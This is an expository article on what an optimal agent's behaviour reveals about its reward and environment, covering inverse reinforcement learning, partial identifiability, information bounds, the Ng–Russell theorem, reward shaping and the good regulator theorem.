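# What an agent's optimal behaviour reveals about its reward and its environment

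## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

An optimal agent's actions depend on what earns it reward and on how its environment responds to what it does. An observer who sees only the actions can try to infer either one. For example, a mouse in a room of yellow and blue boxes might always chew into a yellow box and ignore the blue ones. An observer who knows that the mouse always finds the cheese learns where the cheese is. An observer who packed the boxes knows where the cheese is and learns that the mouse wants it. An observer who knows neither fact cannot distinguish a mouse that likes cheese and finds it in yellow boxes from a mouse that avoids cheese and knows it is in the blue ones, because both behave the same way.

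Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour, usually with the environment known. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to revealed preference in economics. Its uses, they write, include studying animal behaviour and learning rewards for engineering tasks where nobody can write a good reward by hand. How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on the use. An engineer who only wants a machine to imitate an expert can use a false reward if it yields the right actions, but a scientist who wants to know what the expert was trying to achieve needs the true one.

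The opposite inference, from behaviour and a known goal to the environment, has drawn attention more recently. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) draw a triangle whose corners are the environment, the goal and the policy (the rule by which the agent picks actions). Any two corners provide evidence about the third. Planning goes from environment and goal to policy, inverse reinforcement learning goes from policy and environment to goal, and the paper's result goes from policy and goal to environment. A planner who knows the environment and the goal can always find an optimal policy, but the other two inferences can be ambiguous because many goals, and many environments, can lead to the same policy.

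### Environment, reward and policy

An environment consists of n states, m actions and a set of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A common name for this is a controlled Markov process, where "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. For each of the nm pairs of state and action, the n probabilities must add up to 1, so only n − 1 of them are free. A full description of the environment therefore takes nm(n − 1) numbers, which is 1,900 for 20 states and 5 actions.

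The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the number the agent receives at each step. Many papers let it depend on the state alone, or on the state and action. Within one environment, averaging R(s, a, s′) over the possible next states gives a reward R(s, a) that ranks all policies in the same way. But Skalse and Abate point out that the averaged reward is equivalent to the original only under one particular set of transition probabilities. An observer who is unsure of the environment, or who compares several, therefore has to distinguish between the two forms.

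A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by a further factor of γ for each step of delay. The value function of a policy gives, for every state, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onward. The action value, by custom written Q(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. Under the best possible behaviour these quantities satisfy the Bellman equation:

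V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

V appears on both sides, but the equation has exactly one solution. If two different guesses for V are substituted into the right-hand side, the results differ by at most γ times the largest gap between the guesses, so repeated substitution converges to this solution from any starting guess.

Suppose the mouse finds cheese in a yellow box with chance 0.9 and in a blue box with chance 0.2. Cheese is worth 1, an empty box is worth 0, γ is 0.9, and after each box the mouse needs one step to return to its starting point. If the mouse always chooses yellow, the value V of the starting point satisfies V = 0.9 + 0.81V, so V is about 4.74. Opening a blue box once and then returning to yellow gives 0.2 + 0.81 × 4.74, or about 4.04. The mouse therefore chooses yellow, and it would do the same if the chances were 0.6 and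 0.5, or if cheese were worth 10.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. This is slightly stricter than requiring the highest expected total reward from the start. Skalse and Abate note that a policy can reach that total and still take poor actions in states it never visits. The stricter definition is more useful to an observer who sees the whole policy, because it makes the action in every state count as evidence.

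*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) recalls that there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so an agent gains nothing by also using its history. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that with finitely many states and actions, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. There may be several optimal policies, but they all have the same value function.

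To infer an agent's reward or environment from its behaviour, the observer also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent's policy follows from its reward. The simplest assumption is that the policy is optimal. Other models assume that the agent takes every action with some probability but favours the better ones. These models fit people and animals better, and they change how much the observer can learn.

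### What unlimited data can settle

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value, and partially identified if such data would only narrow it to a set of possible values. The distinction concerns what remains unknown even with unlimited data, not uncertainty from noise or small samples.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a source of data as a function f that takes a reward and returns what the observer would see in the limit, for instance the set of optimal policies. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same cell if f(R₁) = f(R₂). These cells form a partition of all possible rewards, meaning that every reward is in exactly one cell. With unlimited data, the observer can find the cell that contains the true reward but can't narrow it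 down further, since all rewards in that cell would have produced the same data. If every cell holds a single reward, the data identify the reward. One kind of data is more informative than another if its partition is finer, that is, if it splits some of the other's cells and merges none.

If the observer knows what is in the mouse's boxes and learns which choices are optimal, they can distinguish only three groups of rewards: those that are higher for cheese than for an empty box, those that are lower for cheese, and those that are equal for both, which make either colour optimal. The observer never learns how much the mouse likes cheese. The set of all rewards under which the observed behaviour would be optimal is called the feasible reward set.

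How finely an observer can distinguish rewards depends on what behaviour the observer sees. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), put two rewards in the same class only if they lead to identical behaviour in every possible environment, which is a much stricter test than identical behaviour in one. Some rewards still share a class, because doubling a reward or adding the same amount to it in every state never changes what an agent does.

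Environments sort into cells in the same way. If the mouse's taste for cheese is fixed and the two chances vary, each possible environment is a point in a square, with the chance for yellow boxes along one side and the chance for blue along the other. The mouse prefers yellow on one side of the diagonal and blue on the other. On the diagonal the boxes tie, but an observer who spreads belief evenly over the square gives the diagonal probability zero, because a line has no area. Seeing the mouse choose yellow rules out the half where it prefers blue and leaves every point in the other half possible. Adding goals makes the cells smaller but doesn't necessarily reduce them to points. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) shows that even someone who knows the optimal actions for all rewards on states and actions can determine the transition probabilities only up to an equivalence class.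 How much the optimal actions for a finite set of rewards would reveal is still an open problem.

### Measuring what stays unknown

A partition shows which possibilities survive, but not how much the observer has gained by ruling out the others. For that the observer needs a prior, a probability distribution over rewards or environments before seeing any behaviour, and a measure of uncertainty. Claude Shannon supplied the measure in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

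H = Σ pᵢ log (1/pᵢ)

Logarithms are to base 2 throughout, so entropy is measured in bits. Suppose the cheese is in one of four boxes. If all four are equally likely, the entropy is log 4 = 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions are always enough to find the cheese. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits, and asking about the boxes from most to least likely takes 1.75 questions on average. With k possibilities, entropy is greatest when all are equally likely, where it equals log k, and it is zero when the observer is certain.

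Shannon derived the formula from three requirements. The measure should vary smoothly with the probabilities. When all possibilities are equally likely, it should grow with their number. If someone splits one choice into two successive ones, the total uncertainty should equal the uncertainty of the first plus the average uncertainty of the second. Only this formula meets all three requirements, up to the choice of unit, though Shannon thought its real justification lay in what one could do with it.

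Mutual information is the expected fall in the entropy of one variable from learning another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains in X after one learns Y, averaged over the values of Y. If two of the four equally likely boxes are on the left and two on the right, and the observer sees only which way the mouse turns, two possibilities remain. The entropy drops from 2 bits to 1, so the mutual information between the cheese's position and the turn is 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so H(Y) − H(Y | X) is also 1 bit. The turn has 1 bit of entropy before one knows where the cheese is and none afterwards. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if the two variables are independent.

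Transition probabilities are real numbers, and specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. For this case, Shannon replaced the sum in entropy with an integral over a probability density, h(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, now called differential entropy. For a variable spread evenly over a region of volume v, it equals log v. Suppose p is the chance that a yellow box holds cheese, and an observer regards all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The differential entropy is log 1 = 0 bits. Once the observer learns whether p lies above or below one half, the remaining range has length 1/2 and the differential entropy is −1 bit. It can be negative because it is not an absolute measure of uncertainty. If p is written as a percentage, the same two states of knowledge have differential entropies of log 100 and log 50, about 6.64 and 5.64 bits, but the fall is still 1 bit.

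A change of scale shifts every differential entropy by the same amount, but other changes of coordinates do not. If we describe the box by p² instead of p, where p² is the chance that two yellow boxes in a row both hold cheese, the observer's beliefs stay the same but their differential entropy becomes about −0.44 bits. Learning that p is above one half leaves the entropy at −0.44 bits, while learning that p is below one half lowers it by 2 bits, to −2.44. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average fall is again 1 bit.

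The agreement is no accident. A change of coordinates stretches some parts of the range and squeezes others, and it shifts the differential entropy by the average logarithm of the stretching. Before the observation that average runs over the whole range. Afterwards it runs over one half or the other, and averaging over both halves restores the original figure. The shift is therefore the same in h(X) and in the average of h(X | Y), and it cancels when one subtracts. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* contains a second way to see this, by writing mutual information as the average of

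log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Mutual information is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Here it compares the true joint distribution of two variables with the one that would hold if they were independent. Changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, and so does the mutual information. A statement such as "this policy carries 10 bits about the environment" therefore does not depend on whether one describes the environment in probabilities, percentages or odds. It still depends on the prior. An observer with an even prior over the square of possible box contents gains 1 bit from the mouse's choice, while one who was already 90% sure that yellow boxes were the better bet gains only about 0.47 bits.

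### A ceiling of n log m bits

However complicated the reward and the environment may be, a deterministic policy that looks only at the present state is a short list. It assigns one of m actions to each of n states, which makes m × m × … × m = mⁿ possible policies. The entropy of a choice among mⁿ possibilities is at most log mⁿ, or n log m. Now let X be anything at all that the observer would like to know, and let Π be the optimal policy. By the symmetry of mutual information,

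I(X; Π) = H(Π) − H(Π | X) ≤ H(Π) ≤ n log m

because the entropy that remains in a finite list of policies cannot be negative. Learning which policy is optimal therefore yields at most n log m bits on average about the reward, the environment, or any other subject.

With 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰ deterministic policies, about 95 trillion, so an observer can learn at most 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46.4 bits, from seeing one. Even if all of that information were about the environment, the observer would gain about one bit for every 41 of the environment's 1,900 free transition probabilities. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) proved in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that one optimal policy can reach this limit exactly.

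The bound applies only to the policy. Someone who watches the agent also sees which state follows each action, and these transitions are direct evidence about the environment even if the agent acts at random. If the environment is already known, the transitions add nothing about the reward, so the bound holds for the whole record of behaviour. An agent that can pursue k different goals has a policy for each, which raises the bound to k × n log m. If the policy consists of exact probabilities of taking each action, there is no longer a finite list of possible policies, so the counting argument gives no bound.

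The same ceiling applies to the reward and the environment taken together, but an observer who knows neither may learn nothing about either one separately. Suppose the mouse is equally likely to like or avoid cheese, and, independently, the cheese is equally likely to be in the yellow box or the blue one. An observer who knows the mouse's taste learns 1 bit about the cheese's location from the mouse's choice, and one who knows the location learns 1 bit about the taste. For an observer who knows neither, both tastes and both locations are still equally likely after the choice. This observer learns 1 bit about the pair, because the choice rules out two of the four combinations, but 0 bits about the taste or the location alone.

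## 1964 to 2000: why one optimal policy does not fix the reward

Control engineers worked on this problem long before computer scientists did. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked which cost functions a given controller minimises, where a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. He considered only linear systems, in which the state's rate of change is a weighted sum of the state's components and the control. His controllers were also linear, setting the control to a fixed weighted sum of the state's components. Each cost is the total, over all future time, of the square of the control plus a nonnegative quadratic function of the state.

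A cart on a frictionless track has position x and velocity v, and a force u gives it an acceleration of u. The controller u = −x − 2v brings the cart to rest at x = 0, and of all controllers that do so, it has the lowest total of x² + 2v² + u² over the run. It also has the lowest total of x² + 2cxv + 2v² + u² for any c between about −1.4 and 1.4. Because 2xv is the rate at which x² changes, the extra term adds up to −c times the square of the starting position, whatever the cart does on its way to rest at zero. This shifts every such controller's total by the same amount, so the same controller remains the best. Outside that range of c, the expression would be negative in some states, which Kalman did not allow.

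Some controllers, such as u = −x − v, also bring the cart to rest but are not optimal for any of Kalman's costs. For systems with a single control input, Kalman showed that a controller is optimal for some such cost exactly when it is stable and its feedback does not amplify disturbances at any frequency. For the cart, this means that the square of the weight on velocity must be at least twice the weight on position. The first controller meets this condition, since 4 is more than 2, but u = −x − v does not, since 1 is less than 2.

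Whether a controller passes the test depends on which costs one allows. *Optimality of linear control systems* (Kreindler and Jameson, 1972) allowed a term that multiplies the state by the control, and showed that every linear feedback rule of this kind is then optimal for some quadratic cost. For the failed controller, one such cost is (u + x + v)², which is zero when the force follows the controller's rule and positive otherwise. With costs this flexible, an observer learns nothing about a controller from the fact that it is optimal. *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (Casti, 1980) went beyond linear systems and derived the conditions that two costs must satisfy to produce the same optimal feedback for fixed dynamics.

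Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the question to machine learning under the name of inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked it out for Markov decision processes, each of which is an environment of the kind described above together with a reward.

### The Ng–Russell theorem

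Let the reward depend only on the state, so that R is a list of n numbers. Let P_a be the n × n matrix whose row s holds the probabilities of each next state if the agent takes action a in s, and let P_π be the same matrix for the actions that the policy π picks. Ng and Russell proved that π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inequality has to hold in every row, one for each state. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives the inequality from the Bellman equation in a few lines.

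Under a policy π, the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. The inverse exists when γ is below 1 because the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + … then converges to it. Its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, with later visits discounted.

An agent that takes action a once and then goes back to π has expected return R + γP_aV. The policy is optimal exactly when no such departure increases the expected return in any state. If one did, the agent could do better than π by making it every time it was in that state. If none does, V satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which has only one solution, so no policy can achieve more than V. The condition for optimality is therefore R + γP_πV ≥ R + γP_aV for every action a. R cancels, because the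 agent gets the present state's reward whatever it does next, and dividing by γ leaves (P_π − P_a)V ≥ 0. Substituting the formula for V gives the theorem.

For an observer who knows the environment and the policy, R is the only unknown. The theorem gives one linear inequality for each state and each action the agent did not take there, for a total of n(m − 1) inequalities in n unknowns. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is 80 inequalities in 20 unknowns. Each inequality restricts R to one side of a flat boundary, so the region that satisfies all of them is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two feasible rewards is also feasible. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also assumes a minimum and a maximum reward in each state, which makes the feasible set a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces.

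Constant rewards within those limits always belong to this set. If every state gives the reward c, every state has the value c/(1 − γ). P_πV and P_aV both average this one number, so they are equal and all the inequalities hold as equalities. Every policy is therefore optimal for a constant reward. Amin and Singh point out that, as a result, no method can be guaranteed to recognise a constant reward, because an agent that has one might happen to behave exactly like an agent whose reward varies between states. Since the set is convex, it also contains every reward between the true one and a constant. These rewards rank the states in the same order as the true reward, but the differences between states can be arbitrarily small.

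### One choice among three states

A small example shows how little a single policy can reveal. In state 1, action a leads to state 2 and action b leads to state 3. The agent then stays in that state forever. The states give rewards of r₁, r₂ and r₃ per step, and the observer sees the agent choose a.

State 2 has the value r₂/(1 − γ) and state 3 has the value r₃/(1 − γ). In its first row, the theorem's inequality becomes

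(r₂ − r₃)/(1 − γ) ≥ 0

The other two rows reduce to 0 ≥ 0, because in states 2 and 3 both actions do the same thing. So the observer learns only that state 2 is worth at least as much as state 3. The reward r₁ does not affect this constraint, since the agent collects it before its choice takes effect. If all three rewards lie between 0 and 1, the possible rewards fill a cube, and the agent's choice rules out half of it.

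The feasible rewards include (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, −1) and (5, 1, 0). An agent with the first reward seeks out state 2, while one with the second only wants to avoid state 3. An agent with the third would most like to remain in state 1 but cannot. Any of the three rewards is enough to predict what the agent will do in this environment. If an added action let the agent stay in state 1, however, the agent with (5, 1, 0) would stay, the one with (0, 1, 0) would still leave for state 2, and the one with (0, 0, −1) would be indifferent between the two. Watching the agent in this second environment would therefore help tell these rewards apart. The size of the gap between r₂ and r₃ would still be hard to judge, because an optimal agent chooses action a whether the gap is tiny or huge. An agent that sometimes took the worse action, and did so more often when the gap was small, would reveal more about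 the gap's size.

### Rewards that differ by a potential

The same ambiguity matters to designers of learning agents, who often add rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal and need to know which additions leave the best behaviour unchanged. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) quotes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

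Klassen gives a simplified version in which each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 to the reward for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. The agent can then gain 1 by stepping back and forth, and can repeat this forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 from the reward for every step away from the goal, the two steps total −2, as they did under the original reward.

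Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, follow the agent along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Over the first T steps, the discounted sum of the additions is

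[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with its negative in the third, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T). Φ is bounded because there are finitely many states, so γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The additions therefore sum to −Φ(s₀) on every path. Every policy's value from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the policies keep their order and the optimal ones remain optimal. The cart's extra cost cancelled for the same reason, with a multiple of x² as the potential.

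The transition probabilities play no part in this argument, so potential shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, conversely, without assumptions about the environment, any change of reward other than potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number can lead an agent to a policy that is suboptimal for the original reward. This agrees with the narrower ambiguity that Amin and Singh found for rewards on states alone, because the shaping term generally depends on both the present state and the next one. It depends on just one of them, whatever the environment, only if the potential is the same everywhere, in which case shaping only adds a constant.

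Shaping can completely change an agent's apparent motive. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the three states give rewards of 0, 1 and 0. Their optimal values are 9, 10 and 0, which the designer can use as the potential. After shaping, action a in state 1 gives 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 and action b gives −9. Staying in state 2 now gives 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and staying in state 3 still gives 0. Under the original reward, the agent plans ahead to reach state 2, where it receives a reward at every step. Under the shaped reward, no action gives a positive reward, and the agent avoids b because of its immediate reward of −9. An observer who sees the agent choose a cannot tell which reward the agent has.

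Within one fixed environment, many other changes of reward also leave the optimal policy alone. To find them all, let the reward depend on the state and the action, and use the optimal value function V as the potential. After shaping, the best action in each state has an average reward of 0, and every other action has a reward equal to minus the loss from taking it. The policy shows where the zeros are but not how large the losses are. Undoing the shaping gives every reward for which π is optimal:

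R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − L(s, a)

V can be any function of the state. The loss L(s, a) is zero if π takes action a in state s, and can be any non-negative number otherwise. With 20 states and 5 actions, the formula builds the 100 numbers in the reward from 20 values and the 80 losses for actions π doesn't take. The observer learns nothing about the values, and learns only that the losses aren't negative. Skalse and colleagues characterise the changes that preserve the whole set of optimal policies in a given task. This requirement is slightly stricter, because every suboptimal action has to stay suboptimal.

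Suppose a mouse chooses between cheese and an empty box in one room, and later between water and an empty bowl in another. If the mouse came to value water a thousand times more, it would still make the same two choices. This change is neither a shaping nor a rescaling of the whole reward, and it would matter if the mouse had to choose between cheese and water.

### Rules for choosing one reward

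Ng and Russell wanted a single usable reward, so they added a criterion for choosing among the feasible ones. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the motive: a useful reward should distinguish wanted from unwanted behaviour, which a constant reward cannot do. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the largest margin. Since doubling a reward also doubles the margin, they had to limit the reward's size. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this limit and an optional penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. The penalty favours sparse rewards, which are zero in most states.

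In the three-state example, let each reward lie between −1 and 1 and let γ again be 0.9. The margin is (r₂ − r₃)/(1 − 0.9), and the rule chooses the rewards that maximise

10(r₂ − r₃) − λ(|r₁| + |r₂| + |r₃|)

The answer is (0, 1, −1) for any λ between 0 and 10. Above 10, the penalty outweighs the margin and the answer is (0, 0, 0). When λ is exactly 0, r₁ can be anything. The agent behaved the same way in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the observer's choice of λ. The conclusion that state 1 has zero reward comes from the penalty, because the agent's behaviour provides no evidence about state 1.

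A preference for sparse rewards can still be sensible. The Gradient shows a reward from Ng and Russell's work in which only one state has a nonzero reward. An observer who expects a task to have a single goal has good reason to look for such a reward, but this expectation has to come from outside the data. If it is wrong, no amount of watching the same policy in the same environment will correct it.

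Later researchers varied the criterion. IISc's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include maximum-margin methods among the secondary objectives that researchers impose to get a unique answer, and cite Ng and Russell's method and a 2006 method by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich. The 2006 method requires the expert's behaviour to beat each alternative by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. Amin and Singh describe every such rule as picking one point in the feasible set. Observing the agent in another environment may then show that the chosen point was wrong.

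Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by trying to match the expert's performance without having to identify its reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer can measure, such as a car's speed or its distance from other cars, with unknown weights. If a learner's policy produces the same expected discounted totals of these features as the expert's, it earns the same expected reward whatever the weights are. Their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance on the expert's reward, though it may never recover that reward.

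### Degenerate rewards in 2026

Recent methods face the same difficulty. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) learn from several imperfect demonstrators. They assume an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's total reward falls short of the best possible, and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Each limit adds another linear constraint, so a new demonstrator can shrink the set of feasible rewards but never enlarge it.

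A new demonstrator will shrink the set of feasible rewards if its limit on lost reward is small enough and it spends enough time on state-action pairs that nobody had visited before. Before it arrives, the set includes a reward that gives the same positive value to every pair visited so far and zero to the rest, because all the earlier demonstrators are optimal under that reward. The new demonstrator loses reward whenever it visits a new pair, and if the loss exceeds its limit, the observer can discard this reward.

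No demonstrator can exclude the constant reward in this way. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere but still allows 1/(nm) for every state and action. Under that reward all policies earn the same, so no demonstrator falls short of the optimum. To get rid of such degenerate rewards, the method can use information about how much better some demonstrators are than others. It can also choose the feasible reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline policy that the observer knows, or assumes, to be much worse. The baseline is new evidence if the observer knows this, and otherwise it is an assumption of the same sort as sparsity.

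Kim and colleagues tested the baseline rule on a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible total under the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. It barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, under a standard method that assumes agents choose with some randomness and fits a single reward to all the demonstrations. However, a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, because every policy is optimal under it. The learned reward is therefore nearly compatible with optimal behaviour, but it may not resemble the true reward.

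Their other experiment used a measure on which a constant reward does badly. They trained a small language model to score sequences of calls to arithmetic tools, using five demonstrators who each knew how to use one of the five tools. They then measured how often the model scored the optimal answer above one with at most a single error. The standard method averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 that a constant reward would achieve, while the new method achieved 0.752 with all five demonstrators.

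## 1970 to 2004: the first bounds on control in terms of information

Ng and Russell's observer knows the environment and tries to infer the reward. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, had already taken the controller's purpose as given and asked how much information about a system it needs in order to control that system. An observer who sees a controller succeed can therefore conclude that it had at least that much information.

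### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, wanted to prove that control requires modelling. They hoped to give the study of the brain a theoretical basis, since a brain that keeps its owner alive is also a regulator.

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system is in a random state S, a regulator responds with an action A, and S and A together determine an outcome Z. For an air-conditioned room, S might be the weather, A the machine's setting and Z the room's temperature. The regulator's rule gives the probability of each action in each state, so the regulator may respond to the same weather differently. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that no other rule gives the outcome a lower entropy.

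The main step of the proof shows that under an optimal regulator, each state always leads to a single outcome. Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally likely, and the room is always comfortable on mild and hot days. On cold days the regulator heats the room half the time, which makes it comfortable, and otherwise does nothing, which leaves it chilly. The room is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and chilly with probability 1/6, so the outcome's entropy is 0.65 bits. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy, and the regulator can do this by heating more often on cold days. If it always heats then, the entropy falls to zero. The same argument applies to any regulator that produces two different outcomes in one state, so no such regulator is optimal.

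Several actions may still produce the same outcome in the same state, as when two heaters work equally well. Conant and Ashby regard a random choice between them as needless complexity, since a regulator that always takes the same action in a given state performs just as well. They call the simplest optimal regulator a model of the system in the sense that its action is a deterministic function of the system's state.

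### Why the slogan claims too much

Conant and Ashby's proof covers only good regulators without needless complexity, although their paper's title refers to every good regulator. They acknowledged this limit, and Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also point it out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*.

The word "model" is more misleading, because a deterministic function can assign the same action to every state. Suppose the regulator controls a valve in a water pipe, S is the pressure upstream and Z is the flow. If the valve is always shut, the flow is zero at any pressure. The outcome has zero entropy, so this regulator is optimal, and its rule is as simple as possible. But its action has no mutual information with the pressure, so it is hard to call it a model of the water supply. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024) makes this objection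 and treats the theorem as a result about entropy, not about models. It also repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that holds a room at 350 °F (177 °C), which counts as a good regulator because the temperature is perfectly predictable.

The proof also lets the action depend directly on the state, so the regulator never has to work out the state from incomplete evidence. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) argues that the theorem has little direct use in studying neural networks, partly because its premises are so unlikely to hold in practice.

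Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, in which the model depends on an observer. Their agent and environment are deterministic. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the two together never leave a set of good states. An observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently with its sensor readings. The beliefs may be trivial. For the shut valve, they could be a single unchanging belief that the pressure might be anything. A different observer might attribute different beliefs to the same agent.

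### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, looked for conditions under which a regulator must hold a model in its memory. His regulator stores a summary of a first round of information, then acts on that summary and some new data. Its actions must maximise expected utility, and the summary must contain no more information than this requires.

Suppose a mouse gets a clue in the morning, after which the chance that a yellow box holds cheese is either 0.6 or 0.9. In the evening it can open the box or take a crumb instead. If the crumb is always worth half as much as the cheese, the mouse should open the box after either clue, so it doesn't need to remember which one it got. If the crumb is sometimes worth three-quarters as much, the mouse should then open the box only if the chance of cheese is 0.9, so it has to remember the clue. If the crumb can have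 any value between zero and that of the cheese, the mouse's memory has to distinguish any two clues that give different probabilities.

Wentworth's general condition is that whenever two sets of early data give different posterior distributions (the probabilities of the system's states given the early data), the best action differs for some later data. The summary must then distinguish the two sets. If they give the same posterior distribution, the best actions are always the same, and storing the difference would waste memory. The summary therefore corresponds one to one with the posterior distribution.

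The shut valve does not meet this condition, because the best action there never depends on the pressure. Many real regulators won't meet Wentworth's conditions either. A regulator with spare memory can store the raw data, and one that faces only a few kinds of choice can store less than the posterior. Even when the conditions hold, the mouse could record its two clues as any two distinct marks instead of the numbers 0.6 and 0.9.

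*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* keeps Conant and Ashby's aim of minimising entropy but gives the regulator incomplete information. The simplest optimal action again depends on the data only through the posterior. This result describes how the regulator's outputs depend on its inputs, but does not establish whether it computes a posterior internally.

### What one observed bit is worth

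Conant and Ashby's theorem applies only to optimal regulators. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, found a bound that applies to any controller, good or bad. They compared controllers that observe the system with blind ones, whose actions are independent of its state. Let S be the state before the action A, and S′ the state afterwards. Then

H(S) − H(S′) ≤ B + I(S; A)

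The left-hand side is the entropy that the controller removes in one step. B is the most that any blind controller could remove, starting from any distribution of states. A term like B is necessary because many systems settle without any observation, as a marble does in a bowl.

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a system with two states and a controller that can either swap them or do nothing, like a lamp with a switch that flips it between on and off. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to start on or off. A blind controller leaves its state as uncertain as before, so B is 0. A controller that observes the lamp can press the switch only when it is on, so the lamp always ends up off. The action carries 1 bit of information about the initial state, and the controller removes 1 bit of entropy, the maximum the theorem allows.

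Suppose there is also a second lamp, equally likely to start on or off, which a timer always turns off. The pair starts with 2 bits of entropy. The timer removes 1 bit whatever the controller does, so B is 1 bit. A controller that observes the first lamp can remove the other bit too. One that observes only the timed lamp also gets 1 bit of information, but it removes no more entropy than a blind controller.

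Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), prove the theorem by considering each action separately. On the occasions when the controller takes a particular action a, the initial state has entropy H(S | a). A blind controller that always took a, and started from the same distribution, would produce the same results. The entropy removed on these occasions is therefore at most B:

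H(S | a) − H(S′ | a) ≤ B

Averaging over the actions gives H(S | A) − H(S′ | A) ≤ B. Learning which action the controller took cannot increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so H(S′) is at least H(S′ | A), and therefore at least H(S | A) − B. Subtracting from H(S) gives

H(S) − H(S′) ≤ H(S) − H(S | A) + B = I(S; A) + B

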